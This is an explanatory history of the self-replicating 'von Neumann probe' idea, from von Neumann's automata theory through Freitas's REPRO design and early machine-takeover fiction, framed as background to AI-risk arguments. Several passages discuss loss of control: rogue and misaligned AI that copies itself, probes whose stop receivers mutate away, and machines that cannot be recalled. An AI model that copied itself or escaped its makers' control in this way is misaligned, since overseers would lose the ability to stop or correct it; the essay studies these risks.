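# From von Neumann Probes to AI-Risk Arguments: A History of the Runaway-Probe Idea

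## What is a runaway probe, and what did von Neumann prove about self-copying machines?

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, including the instructions for building further copies. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and copies itself there from local materials. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, but the name came after his time, and people dispute whether he deserves the credit. A runaway probe is a self-copying probe that keeps spreading or acting when its makers can no longer stop it.

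Nobody has built any of these machines, but the idea is more than seventy years old. Von Neumann worked out the theory of self-copying in the late 1940s. Science-fiction writers later imagined the berserker, a self-reproducing weapon that goes on destroying life after its makers are gone. Astronomers used the idea in discussing the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no alien visitors or machines although the galaxy is old enough for someone to have crossed it many times. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that humanity could permanently lose control of a machine. Their argument resembles the older idea but may not have grown out of it.

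A runaway probe is a machine that copies itself, works far from its makers, acts without waiting for orders, and cannot be recalled by its makers. Many machines have some of these properties. A Bracewell probe, an autonomous spacecraft that looks for a civilisation at another star and tries to talk to it, is distant and independent but need not copy itself. If one that doesn't copy itself goes wrong, there is only one faulty machine. A computer virus copies itself and runs unattended, but on hardware that people can usually reach and switch off.

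An interstellar probe more or less has to act on its own, using whatever its makers put into it before launch, because signals take so long to travel. Light takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star, so a probe there would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question. A probe on the far side of the galaxy would wait well over a hundred thousand years.

Makers could in principle stop even a distant swarm, because a radio signal travels faster than any spacecraft, though it would take a very long time. They lose that power if they die out, if the machines stop responding to the signal, or if some copies never receive it. A probe can be a runaway without malfunctioning, if it keeps doing exactly what its makers asked long after they have changed their minds.

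The vocabulary of AI risk only partly overlaps with this one. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside the control of any human or institution. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Irreversible escape means losing control of a machine in a way that no later human action could undo, as would happen with a runaway probe.

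Usage varies, though. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls an autonomous AI "potentially rogue" if it is capable of doing catastrophic harm to a large share of humanity. His simplest scenario is a person who deliberately builds one to kill, so even an AI that does what its maker wants can count as rogue. His definition doesn't require self-copying, but the essay includes it among the advantages that could carry an AI past human intelligence, because a program can replicate itself on other computers and pool what the copies learn.

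### The puzzle von Neumann started from

People imagined machines that reproduce long before anyone knew how one might work. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea from the late 1600s through Victorian writers such as Samuel Butler. Von Neumann (1903–1957) supplied a design. He wanted general principles for machines far more complicated than any that existed, and he looked to living things because they were already that complicated.

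Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, contains the essential argument. He presented it again at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and in 1952 and 1953 he wrote much of a long technical manuscript. His colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed the work, and the book came out in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

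In the lecture, von Neumann describes a conflict between biology and common sense. Plants and animals produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become more elaborate. Common sense suggests that machines can't do this. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, along with the apparatus to read the description and carry it out. So A ought to be more complicated than B. Factories seem to confirm this, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. On this reasoning, every generation of machines would be simpler than the last, and no machine could build another as complicated as itself.

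Von Neumann solved this problem by building on the work of Alan Turing, who in the 1930s had described a universal computing machine. Turing's machine is a fixed device that, given a coded description of any other computing machine, can do what that machine would have done. This works even if the other machine is twice its size, because the extra size goes into the description. But Turing's machines only print marks on a tape, and von Neumann needed one that built other machines.

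### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

Von Neumann began with a list of about a dozen simple kinds of parts and imagined large numbers of them floating in a reservoir. Choosing the parts takes some judgement, because a part that is already something like a whole organism assumes the self-copying he wanted to explain, while starting from single atoms turns the problem into one of chemistry.

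He designed a machine from such parts, with three working components. The constructor, A, takes a tape that describes a machine, collects the parts and builds it. People call it a universal constructor because it can build any machine whose description it receives, within the fixed set of parts. The copier, B, copies any tape without interpreting the marks. Von Neumann compared it to the office equipment of his day that read one punched tape and punched an identical one. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The tape consists of ordinary parts from the reservoir, joined in a row that can carry a code.

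Now put a tape into the machine that describes A, B and C, and nothing else. Reproduction goes like this:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape and builds a second A, B and C. This new machine has an empty slot where its tape should be.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and cuts the new machine loose.

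The offspring now has everything its parent had, so it can do the same again.

In the 1949 version, von Neumann reversed the order so that the machine copies before it builds, and he assumed that reading a tape uses it up. The copier therefore has to turn one tape into three if the parent is to reproduce more than once. The constructor uses up one, the offspring takes another, and the parent keeps the third. With only two, the parent would have no tape left and could not reproduce again.

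The scheme works because it uses the tape in two ways. Suppose instead that the tape had to describe everything the offspring receives, including the tape itself. If describing A, B and C takes *n* marks, and describing a tape takes at least one mark for every mark on it, then the tape's length, *L*, would have to be at least *n* + *L*, which is impossible for a finite tape.

In his manuscript, von Neumann found that a machine can't hold a cell-by-cell description of itself inside its own body. His machines are patterns on a grid of cells. Describing a rectangular machine *a* cells wide and *b* cells high takes *ab* numbers, one for each cell, plus six more for its size and position. Each number needs a comma or a full stop after it, so the description takes up at least 2*ab* + 12 cells of tape, more than the *ab* cells in the machine.

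Using the tape twice avoids the difficulty. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, which have to cover only A, B and C. The copier duplicates the tape as a string of marks, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself. The copier has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length.

Von Neumann insisted that his argument was not circular, even though the machine contains a tape that describes the machine itself. He reasoned that an engineer can design A, B and C to handle any tape before deciding what a particular tape will contain. The engineer writes the tape describing the machine only after the design is complete, and inserting that tape changes nothing in A, B or C.

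In the manuscript, von Neumann also considered a machine that copies itself by examining its own parts instead of reading a description from a tape. He raised a practical objection. Examining a working machine means prodding it, and the machine would react, so the original would change during the copying. A tape doesn't change while the machine reads it. He also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description from scratch would run into logical paradoxes.

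In the lecture, von Neumann compared the tape to a gene and the copying of the tape to the fundamental act of reproduction in living cells, about five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He noted that the comparison is imperfect, because a real gene probably holds a few general cues rather than a complete plan like the one on his tape.

### Changed tapes and the complexity threshold

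If the tape describes another device F in addition to the machinery of reproduction, the machine will build an F every time it copies itself. Von Neumann allowed F to be any device the constructor can build.

A mutation, in this setting, is an accidental change in a machine's instructions that its copies inherit. If one mark on this longer tape changes, the effect depends on where the mark is. A change in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A change in the description of F gives the offspring a different device, F′, but doesn't affect its ability to reproduce. Because the copier duplicates the altered tape as faithfully as any other, later generations will build F′ as well. A fault in the parent's body may well stop the parent from reproducing, but it doesn't change the tape.

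Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to mutate and pass the changes on to their copies. He proposed making this a requirement for true self-reproduction, to exclude cases like a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself in a sense. Later engineers mostly wanted machines that could not evolve. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their book, Taylor and Dorin observe that people who design self-copying factories tend to see evolution as a danger, because the designers might lose control of machines that develop unexpected abilities.

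In a probe, F might include the telescope, the transmitter and whatever receives an order to stop. A mutation that disabled the receiver would not reduce the probe's ability to copy itself. Von Neumann's construction does not establish how often copying errors would occur.

Von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build their equals and even their superiors. In 1949 he guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts, assuming a dozen or two simple kinds of part, but he admitted that he had no good estimate. He thought that above the threshold the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine producing others more capable than itself.

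A machine can build something more complicated than itself because its tape can be any length, and a longer tape can describe a more complicated device F. The constructor and copier never have to grow. If an accidental change to the tape makes F more elaborate, the offspring will be more elaborate than the parent and will pass the improvement on.

Von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself, by laying out a design for one that does. His threshold of complication is less well supported, because he said nobody yet knew how to measure complication. His manuscript lists five questions. He could answer the ones about computing, constructing and self-copying, but he offered only a few remarks on the last, whether machines could evolve from simpler to more complicated types. His design allows for such evolution, but it doesn't show that random changes would produce it at a useful rate, or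 at all.

### Floating parts and patterns on a grid

Von Neumann developed the scheme in two settings. The first, described in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), is the kinematic model, a model of moving parts. The parts drift on the surface of an endless lake. There are nine kinds: three sorts of logical switch, a delay, a girder, an artificial muscle that moves things, a cutter, a welder, and a sensor that recognises the other kinds. The tape is a zigzag of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero. The machine floats on the lake too. When a part drifts into it, the machine tests what kind it is, picks it up if the plan requires it, and welds it into place.

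A self-copying machine with moving parts is easy to imagine but very hard to describe exactly. For example, the description must specify how the muscle finds the part that the sensor has just identified. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann use a grid instead, which led to the cellular model. Its space is an infinite sheet of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell follows the same rule, and its new state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours.

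A machine in this world is a pattern of cell states. To reproduce, it extends a "constructing arm", a channel of cells that carries pulses, into an empty area. The pulses set the cells one after another until the area holds the planned pattern, and a last pulse starts the new machine. Burks points out that reproduction is a special case of organised motion in the lake model, whereas motion is a special case of reproduction on the grid, because the only way to move a machine there is to build a copy somewhere else and erase the original.

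The grid made a rigorous proof possible. Burks states the result as an existence theorem that the 29-state grid can contain a self-reproducing machine that is both a universal computer and a universal constructor. Requiring a universal computer excludes trivial cases of reproduction, such as a single cell "reproducing" on a grid where any cell in state "one" turns its neighbours to "one". The constructor is "universal" only for machines that sit idle until something starts them.

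According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *From Idea to Reality*, a 1955 estimate put the machine at about 200,000 cells including its tape, far more than computers of the time could simulate. The first working implementation, which was somewhat simplified, came in 1995. It had about 145,000 cells of tape and about 6,300 cells for the machine that read it.

Neither model comes close to a spacecraft. On the lake, the parts arrive ready-made, so the machine doesn't have to mine, refine or manufacture them. Von Neumann also left out force and energy, though he thought he might later add a battery to the list of parts. The grid has no matter to mine. The basic grid design also has no means of repair, and *From Idea to Reality* describes it as very susceptible to damage from outside. The area around a grid machine has to be empty and inactive, because a stray active pattern can disrupt construction.

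Von Neumann knew about at least some of this. In the discussion after the 1948 lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked him about computers that could replace their own parts after an air raid. Von Neumann replied that machines could certainly be made to repair themselves under suitable conditions. He said this was difficult in practice because metal mostly lacks living tissue's tendency to restore itself after damage.

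Engineers use the term "closure" for the degree to which a self-replicating system can supply every part, material and instruction that its copies need. Von Neumann's machine on the lake supplies all of its own instructions but takes its parts from the surroundings. It would not quite meet the definition in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, which requires a machine to collect and process its own raw materials.

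Von Neumann's result therefore establishes only that self-copying, the first of the four properties of a runaway probe, is logically possible. That still mattered, because before 1948 a sceptic could reasonably have called the idea incoherent. Later engineers relied on his result, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1980 technical study's conclusion that there seem to be "no fundamental inconsistencies or insoluble paradoxes" in the concept. Building such a machine still required a great deal of engineering.

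### Doubling, and why distance soon matters more

Self-copying matters for space travel because the number of machines can grow exponentially. If one machine builds a copy of itself in each period, and every copy does the same, there are 2ⁿ machines after *n* periods. Ten doublings give 1,024 machines, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about a billion. The Milky Way has at least about 100 billion stars. It takes thirty-seven doublings to pass that figure, giving about 137 billion machines.

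The exact number of stars hardly matters, because even if the galaxy has 400 billion, two more doublings will cover them. The doubling time doesn't seem to matter much either, at least at first. If each probe makes one copy a year, 37 doublings take 37 years. At one copy a century they take 3,700 years, which is still a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age.

The doubling calculation assumes that every new copy finds fresh material within reach, but in space that assumption fails quickly. Suppose that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, hop five light-years at a time, and take one year to build a copy at each stop. Each generation then takes 51 years, and after 37 generations the most distant probe is 185 light-years from home. At the density of stars in the Sun's neighbourhood, a sphere of that radius contains roughly 100,000 stars. Doubling would have produced more than 100 billion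 machines by then, or about a million for every star.

The probe population doubles with each generation, but the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the distance travelled, and later with the square, once the expanding ball is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. With the figures above, the probes outnumber the stars within reach at about the twelfth generation, some 60 light-years out. From then on, probes in the interior have no unvisited stars nearby, and only those at the edge add territory.

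After that, the speed of the edge matters most. If each hop covers a distance *d* at speed *v*, and copying takes a time *t*, the edge advances at *d* / (*d*/*v* + *t*). With hops of five light-years at a tenth of light speed, each flight takes 50 years. Crossing 100,000 light-years then takes about 11 million years if copying takes 500 years, 2 million if it takes 50, and just over a million if it takes one. Even if copying were instant, the flights would take a million years. Once copying is much quicker than flying, speeding it up further barely helps, and a faster crossing requires better engines.

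A planet is a different case. Travel times there are short, so doubling can continue until the materials or the space run out.

### Moore's artificial plants

Von Neumann's ideas about self-replicating machines were known only to a small circle of specialists until 1955, when an article by John Kemeny in *Scientific American* brought them to a wider public. A year later, the mathematician Edward F. Moore published a proposal in the same magazine titled "Artificial Living Plants". Freitas and Merkle, who reprint long passages from it, regard it as the first known suggestion of a practical use for such machines.

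Moore thought that nobody would ever build the machine von Neumann had described, because it would be useless except as a demonstration. Moore's own machine would build its duplicates from "materials in nature" instead of ready-made parts. It would draw its energy from sunlight, probably with a solar battery or a steam engine, and use it to refine raw materials, shape them into parts and assemble the parts into a duplicate. Von Neumann's models had covered only the assembly. Moore recommended the seashore for the first machine, because the air would provide nitrogen and oxygen, the water magnesium, sodium and chlorine, and the beach silicon and perhaps aluminium and iron. Later versions might live on the ocean surface or in deserts. Owners would harvest the machines for their materials, as farmers harvest cotton or sugar cane. A machine with a magnesium frame, for example, would be harvested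 for its magnesium.

He acknowledged that an automatic factory would be much simpler to design, but pointed out that it would produce goods at a constant rate, while his plants would multiply. If each plant took a year to reproduce, thirty years of doubling would turn one plant into more than a billion.

The summary on the contents page of Scientific American (1956) presented self-copying machines as an alternative to space travel, suggesting that they might prove "more feasible than spaceships and more profitable." Moore's plants would have copied themselves and worked unattended, but on a beach where their owners could easily reach them.

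Even there, he wrote, people could not let the plants reproduce indefinitely, because the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents. He thought it might be worth building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to preselected places where people could conveniently harvest them.

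## Who first put a self-copying machine into a spacecraft?

The idea of an uncrewed interstellar probe that copies itself entered the scientific literature in 1974, and nobody worked out what one might weigh until 1980. Moore had proposed his self-copying plants for the beach. The British scientist J. D. Bernal had imagined reproducing structures in space in 1929, almost twenty years before von Neumann's lecture, but people lived inside them and ran them.

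### Bernal's globes

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal proposed hollow globes orbiting the Sun, each about ten miles across and home to twenty or thirty thousand people. The builders would hollow out an asteroid and make the first shell from the rock they removed. A finished globe, which Bernal compared to an enormous single-celled plant, would run on sunlight, recycle all its waste and perhaps catch meteoric matter as raw material.

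Bernal thought that a globe which merely kept its inhabitants alive would be little better than a small Earth, and that its main activity should be to grow and reproduce. He took three methods from animals. The inhabitants could build a better globe inside the old one and then break out of it, as a crustacean sheds its shell. They could add new sections in a spiral, like a mollusc. Or they could build a second globe against the outside of the first and release it when it was ready, which is roughly how single-celled animals divide. Bernal thought the last method the most probable, and it is the only one that increases the number of globes.

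As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and for the meteoric matter they needed to grow. Eventually this competition, or the knowledge that the Sun was about to fail, would force some colony to leave the solar system. The journey would take hundreds or thousands of years, so only distant descendants of the first crew would arrive.

Taylor and Dorin credit Bernal with conceiving the first self-reproducing spacecraft, and in their chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* they interpret his globe as a self-maintaining unit much like a living organism. The credit is fair if a crewed vessel counts. But Bernal relied on the people on board to do the building and make the decisions, and he didn't explain how a globe could store or copy its own description, a problem von Neumann later solved. Bernal did contribute a reason for reproducing things to spread, because they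 use up what is nearby and some of them then leave, even if nobody planned an expansion.

### Bracewell's messengers

Thirty years later, astronomers had begun to search for other civilisations by radio. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening at 1,420 megahertz, and Frank Drake was soon preparing to listen to two nearby stars. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University, thought this was unlikely to work.

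Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, argued that the nearest advanced society was probably more than 100 light-years away. About a thousand stars within that distance might have life, so neither society would know which one to listen to or call. The other society would have to run a thousand very powerful transmitters for many years, although for most of the Earth's history nobody here could have heard them.

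He thought such a society would do better to send a modest probe to each of the thousand stars. The probe would orbit in the zone where temperatures suit life, draw its power from the star, and listen for radio signals from planets. It would repeat any signals it picked up, so the inhabitants would hear their own broadcasts again seconds or minutes later. If they repeated the echo back, this would show that they had noticed the probe, and the conversation could begin. A transmitter inside the solar system needs little power to reach us with a strong signal, and we would not have to guess the right star or wavelength.

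Whether this could work depends on how far apart civilisations are, and Bracewell linked that distance to how long they last. He assumed that ten billion stars in the galaxy might support life, and that such a star takes five billion years on average to produce an advanced civilisation. If the number of civilisations stays steady, the fraction of these stars with one at any moment is the average lifetime of a civilisation divided by five billion years.

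Bracewell worked through two cases. If there are ten million societies, one likely star in a thousand has one, and the nearest is about 100 light-years away. The average society lasts five million years, which is ample time to visit a thousand stars. If there are only a thousand societies, one likely star in ten million has one, and the nearest is about 2,000 light-years away. The average society then lasts 500 years, so it would die before even a radio message reached its neighbour. Bracewell warned that his distance estimates were accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and he had no evidence that any of these societies existed.

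Bracewell's 1960 article works through only two separations, 100 and 2,000 light-years. The engineer Robert Freitas later summarized Bracewell as holding that radio is best at about 10 light-years, probes are best at about 100, and contact is practically impossible at 1,000. Later accounts often give this summary.

Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves, so the home society would have to build every one, and the cost would rise with the number of stars. A thousand probes might be affordable, but in his second case there are ten million likely stars within 2,000 light-years, and a rich society might well be unwilling to build that many probes. *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), an essay on a website about interstellar flight, suggests that von Neumann's self-copying machines would have spurred Bracewell's imagination, but gives no evidence that they did.

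### Zuse's germ cell and Dyson's ice boats

Konrad Zuse, who built some of the first programmable computers in Germany, came to the idea of self-copying machines through manufacturing. In *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* (Zuse, 1956), he introduced a "technical germ cell", an industrial counterpart of the biological cell. He returned to it in *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* (Zuse, 1967), which Taylor and Dorin describe in their chapter *More Recent Developments*.

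Zuse's main contribution was the concept of the *Rahmen*, or frame, which is everything outside the machine that it needs to reproduce: raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts, and tools. A machine that needs a more elaborate frame is less independent. Von Neumann's lake, with its finished parts floating past, is an elaborate frame. A bare moon at another star provides very little of what a probe needs, so a probe that lands there must bring or make nearly everything.

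Zuse suspected that the most practical design would keep the instructions and the control system in the frame, outside the machine. This makes sense on Earth and lets people stop the machine by withholding its instructions, but an interstellar probe has to carry its instructions with it. Zuse mentioned space travel only as a use for the distant future. He began building an automatic assembly machine as a first step and gave it up in 1974.

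The physicist Freeman Dyson went further and described a particular mission in a 1970 lecture, long passages of which Freitas and Merkle reprint. A small rocket carries an automaton to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn that Dyson took to be made of dirty ice. The automaton copies itself from the ice and dirt, powered by the weak sunlight there. Its offspring include miniature craft with solar sails, each of which delivers a block of ice to Mars. After a few years, the falling ice has warmed the planet enough for rain.

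Dyson put a self-copying machine into a spacecraft, but in his story none of the offspring sets out to found a colony elsewhere. He also imagined machines on Earth. One lives in the desert, builds itself from ordinary rock and produces electricity. Legislators allow it to multiply on condition that each machine keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned. Another is an "egg machine" that a developing country can buy and that grows into a complete set of basic industries. The seller's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the area while the system is growing. After that, the buyer may interfere with it or modify it.

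Dyson combined von Neumann's and Bernal's ideas in a 1972 lecture named after Bernal's book. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (Dyson, 2002), a reprint of the lecture, self-reproducing machines draw on sunlight and rock among the asteroids and build the floating cities Bernal had wanted. Dyson warned that unwise use of such machines offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He also said their programs would remain "always under human control", but didn't say how. This assurance is easier to accept for his machines than for interstellar ones, because a radio signal from Earth takes at most about an hour and a half to reach Saturn.

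In his 1979 book *Disturbing the Universe*, Dyson added seagoing machines that collect fresh water. He also proposed starting from a germ cell whose descendants would take many different forms and work together, as the cells of an animal do. Zuse had used the same comparison, but Dyson did not cite him.

### Arbib's expanding sphere

In 1974 Michael Arbib, a computer scientist and neuroscientist who had written about von Neumann's automata in the 1960s, proposed a spacecraft that would build copies of itself from the gas between the stars. The machines would reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance from home, so that a sphere of them would move outwards with a constant density. His proposal appeared in a chapter on the likelihood of communicating intelligences on other planets, at a time when most people discussing the subject assumed that civilisations would talk by radio.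 Freitas and Merkle consider Arbib's the first proposal of self-replicating probes in the scientific literature.

The advantage of Arbib's machines is that their message doesn't fade. A radio signal weakens as it spreads over a larger and larger sphere, while the machines multiply to fill the extra area. But his rule needs some adjustment, because if every machine makes one copy at each step, the doubling soon outruns the area of the sphere, just as it outruns the supply of stars. After a dip at the start, the density climbs. By the tenth step the machines are about five times as dense as at the first, and by the twentieth they are more than a thousand times as dense. To keep the density constant, they would have to skip copying at most steps and copy themselves only when their distance from home had grown by another 41 per cent.

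In the same passage Arbib asked, "What if they start to mutate?" The worry about losing control therefore dates from the original scientific proposal.

Freitas and Merkle could not establish whether Arbib got the idea from science fiction, but he might have. Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", for example, ends with the seeds of self-reproducing factories flying off into space.

Arbib's influence on later writers is easier to trace. The science writer Nigel Calder discussed replicating spacecraft in 1978, and Chris Boyce did so in 1979 in *Extraterrestrial Encounter*. According to David Darling's encyclopedia entry *von Neumann probe*, Boyce said that he had taken the idea from Arbib's chapter. Boyce's probe, which has human-level intelligence, flies to a neighbouring star, makes several copies of itself from asteroids or similar material, sends them on to the next stars, and stays to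 explore. Darling adds that the makers could reprogram a distant probe as their technology improved, for instance to build faster engines.

### Freitas designs a probe

These were all sketches. Freitas wanted to know whether the probe's mass and copying time were plausible, and whether a distant planetary system could supply the materials. He says he began the work because Bracewell was sceptical when they discussed the idea. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) called his design REPRO and presented it as a demonstration of plausibility rather than a set of blueprints.

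Freitas started from Project Daedalus, a study that members of the British Interplanetary Society had published in 1978. Daedalus was an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, without slowing down. A self-copying probe has to stop at its destination to build anything, and stopping takes a lot of propellant. Freitas doubled the size of Daedalus to make room for the reproductive equipment and used the doubled craft's engines to slow the probe down. He then needed a much bigger rocket to bring that craft up to speed. At about a hundred tonnes of vehicle for each tonne delivered, the mass rises from 107,000 tonnes for the doubled Daedalus to 10.7 million tonnes for the whole probe.

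| Part of the REPRO design | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Seed | 443 |
| Factory grown from the seed | 346,000 |
| Complete probe without fuel | 560,000 |
| Fuel for one probe | 10.1 million |
| Complete probe with fuel | 10.7 million |

Later summaries give other totals. Freitas and Merkle, for example, put the probe's dry mass at 107,000 tons. The 1980 paper gives 560,000 tonnes for the probe without fuel. Its 107,000-tonne figure is for the doubled Daedalus with full tanks, including about 100,000 tonnes of fuel. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers got mixed up. The online text of the paper comes from an earlier draft, so the printed version may differ somewhat, but the masses in the online text add up.

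The probe accelerates for four years to about 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for another four. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet like Jupiter and lands the seed. Freitas chose a moon about 100 kilometres across, where gravity is so weak that landing is easy and lifting finished parts back into orbit takes little energy.

The seed first spends 500 years building more machines like itself, doubling in mass about every 52 years, until it has become a factory nearly 800 times as heavy. The factory then spends another 500 years building one complete probe. If the seed started on the probe immediately, with only the machines it had brought, the job would take about 390,000 years.

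Thirteen kinds of robot do the work, including miners, refiners, assemblers, repairers and inspectors. The seed carries only nine of these, and takes a power supply and some ageing repair robots from the probe that brought it. It has to build the rest of the robots on the moon.

The instructions for all this are in six identical memory stores, each holding about nine trillion bits, or roughly a terabyte. Three stay near the factory. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon, where an accident at the factory can't destroy them. When the factory equips a new probe, it compares at least three of the old stores to remove most random errors. No store contains a full description of itself. Instead, the machine copies the contents onto a blank store, as with von Neumann's tape.

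### Testing closure, element by element

The central question for any such design is closure, and Freitas tested the material part of it with a long calculation. He listed the probe's parts and their masses, scaling up from Daedalus, and used the materials that the Daedalus report named. That left about 55 per cent of the probe's mass, excluding fuel, unspecified. He filled the gap with the mix of materials that the United States consumed each year from 1972 to 1976, after adjusting it. He left out carbon black, which goes mostly into tyres, along with sand, gypsum and the silver in coins, and gave more weight to the elements that the aerospace and electronics industries use. The resulting list had 84 chemical elements.

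He then compared the list with the materials the probe would find. He assumed that the moon had the composition of an average asteroid and that the giant planet's atmosphere had the same mix of elements as the universe at large. For each element, he divided the amount needed by its abundance in the rock to calculate how much rock the refineries would have to process.

The amount of rock the factory must process depends mostly on the rare elements. Aluminium makes up about 65 per cent of the probe's mass without fuel, but it is common enough that the factory could get all of it from about two kilograms of rock a second over the 500 years that all these figures assume.

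The difficulty is getting enough molybdenum. The probe needs 64,000 tonnes of it, and the moon's rock holds only 1.6 grams per tonne, so the factory has to mine about 40 billion tonnes of rock for molybdenum alone. Freitas calculated that supplying all the elements would take nearly four tonnes of rock a second for five centuries, or about 61 billion tonnes in total.

He considered making the scarcest elements from more common ones in fusion reactors, but rejected the idea because the power supply would weigh nearly seven times as much as the factory. But he thought designers could cut the mass or the building time at least tenfold by choosing materials to match the rock's composition.

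The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium. Following the Daedalus study, Freitas proposed collecting both from the giant planet's atmosphere with factories hanging from hot-air balloons. Helium-3 makes up only about 27 parts per million of the gas, so around 21 factories would have to run continuously for 500 years to fuel one probe. Each factory would last about 19 years, so 560 would have to be built in total.

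Freitas showed that the raw materials for such a probe could exist at another star, in amounts a large factory could extract. His case for the manufacturing is weaker. He assumed a tenfold improvement in refining, and he estimated the output of his fabricating robots by replacing each human worker with a one-tonne machine. Electronics nearly made the design unworkable, because at the production rates of the time the seed would have needed about 700 tonnes of chip-making and assembly equipment, more than its total mass. Freitas avoided this by having some of the robots build more robots for 267 years before they switched to electronics. The arithmetic works, but nobody has shown that a few hundred tonnes of machinery could make every component of its successors without help.

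The design also depends on the seed stopping its growth on the date set in its program. If it kept growing for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory could produce three probes every two years. After 1,500 years of growth, it would turn the entire moon into something like 40,000 probes in 33 years. Freitas presented this as an interesting possibility. REPRO sends status reports home, but Freitas described no order that people at home could send back to stop it.

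### Crossing the galaxy, and paying for it

A newly landed REPRO seed needs 500 years to grow its factory and another 500 to build the first probe. If the probes travel in hops of ten light-years at 12 per cent of light speed, each hop takes about 83 years. They therefore advance ten light-years every 1,083 years and cross 100,000 light-years in about 10.8 million years, which agrees with Freitas's own estimate of roughly ten million. Counting only the 500 years of probe-building at each stop would reduce the crossing to about 5.8 million years.

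More than nine-tenths of that time goes on building, so for REPRO faster factories would help far more than faster engines.

Freitas estimated that a Daedalus would cost about a trillion dollars and REPRO a hundred trillion, so REPRO would have to explore at least a hundred times as many systems to be worth the money. In a companion paper from the same year, Francisco Valdes and Freitas found copying probes superior to non-copying ones for searches of more than about a thousand stars, reaching beyond 100 light-years. Bracewell's plan stopped at roughly that distance. For programmes lasting over a million years and covering more than a million stars, they considered copying the method of choice.

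### Why "von Neumann probe"?

The physicist Frank Tipler used the term "von Neumann probe" in a 1980 paper arguing that intelligent aliens do not exist, and he did more than anyone to popularise it. He may not have coined it, since Freitas and Merkle also cite Boyce's 1979 book for the term. People have often credited Tipler with the idea itself, but his early papers did not mention the previous work on it. Freitas and Merkle call this omission inadvertent, and Tipler corrected it 13 years later.

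Some encyclopedias still say that von Neumann envisioned self-replicating spacecraft, and even that he recommended them for mining moons and asteroids. Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that he described a self-replicating machine for interstellar exploration or communication. Writers sometimes cite Freitas's 1980 paper for the mining claim, but the paper credits von Neumann only with abstract models, not with any spacecraft.

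Freitas and Merkle also object to the name because "von Neumann machine" already means an ordinary computer that keeps its program in memory. They suggest "Arbib machine" as a fairer name but prefer the plain "self-replicating probe". Neither has replaced the older name, which is at least fair in that von Neumann developed the theory of self-copying.

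## How did fiction make the machine a destroyer that outlives its makers?

By 1974, when Arbib asked what would happen if his probes mutated, writers had been imagining machines beyond human control for more than a century. In their stories, people lose control in four main ways: machines design their own successors, a system of factories goes on producing when nobody wants it to, a population of machines evolves, or a weapon carries out its orders after the people who gave them have died. Fred Saberhagen's berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are weapons of this last kind. Like many of the other machines in these stories, they never disobey anyone.

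### Butler's machines and Rossum's formula

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants, that people would become the machines' domestic animals, and that people should destroy every machine at once. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has done something like this. One of its scholars answers the objection that machines can't reproduce. Red clover can't reproduce without bees, he says, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and people do for machines what bees do for clover.

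If machines need people to reproduce, as flowers need bees, people could in principle stop them by refusing to help. The scholar thinks it is nearly too late for that, because people already need machines to stay alive. In George Eliot's 1879 essay "Shadows of the Coming Race", people don't have this option. The narrator imagines machines that feed, repair and reproduce themselves without human help, and that replace people without ever becoming conscious.

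In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", humans and robots fight over the means of making more robots. The robots are artificial people who do most of the work in the factory that produces them. But only the managers have the formula that the late founder, Rossum, wrote for the living material robots are made from. When the robots revolt and surround the factory, the last people on Earth have only the formula to bargain with. Without it the robots will wear out and die off, but the people discover that one of their own group has burned it.

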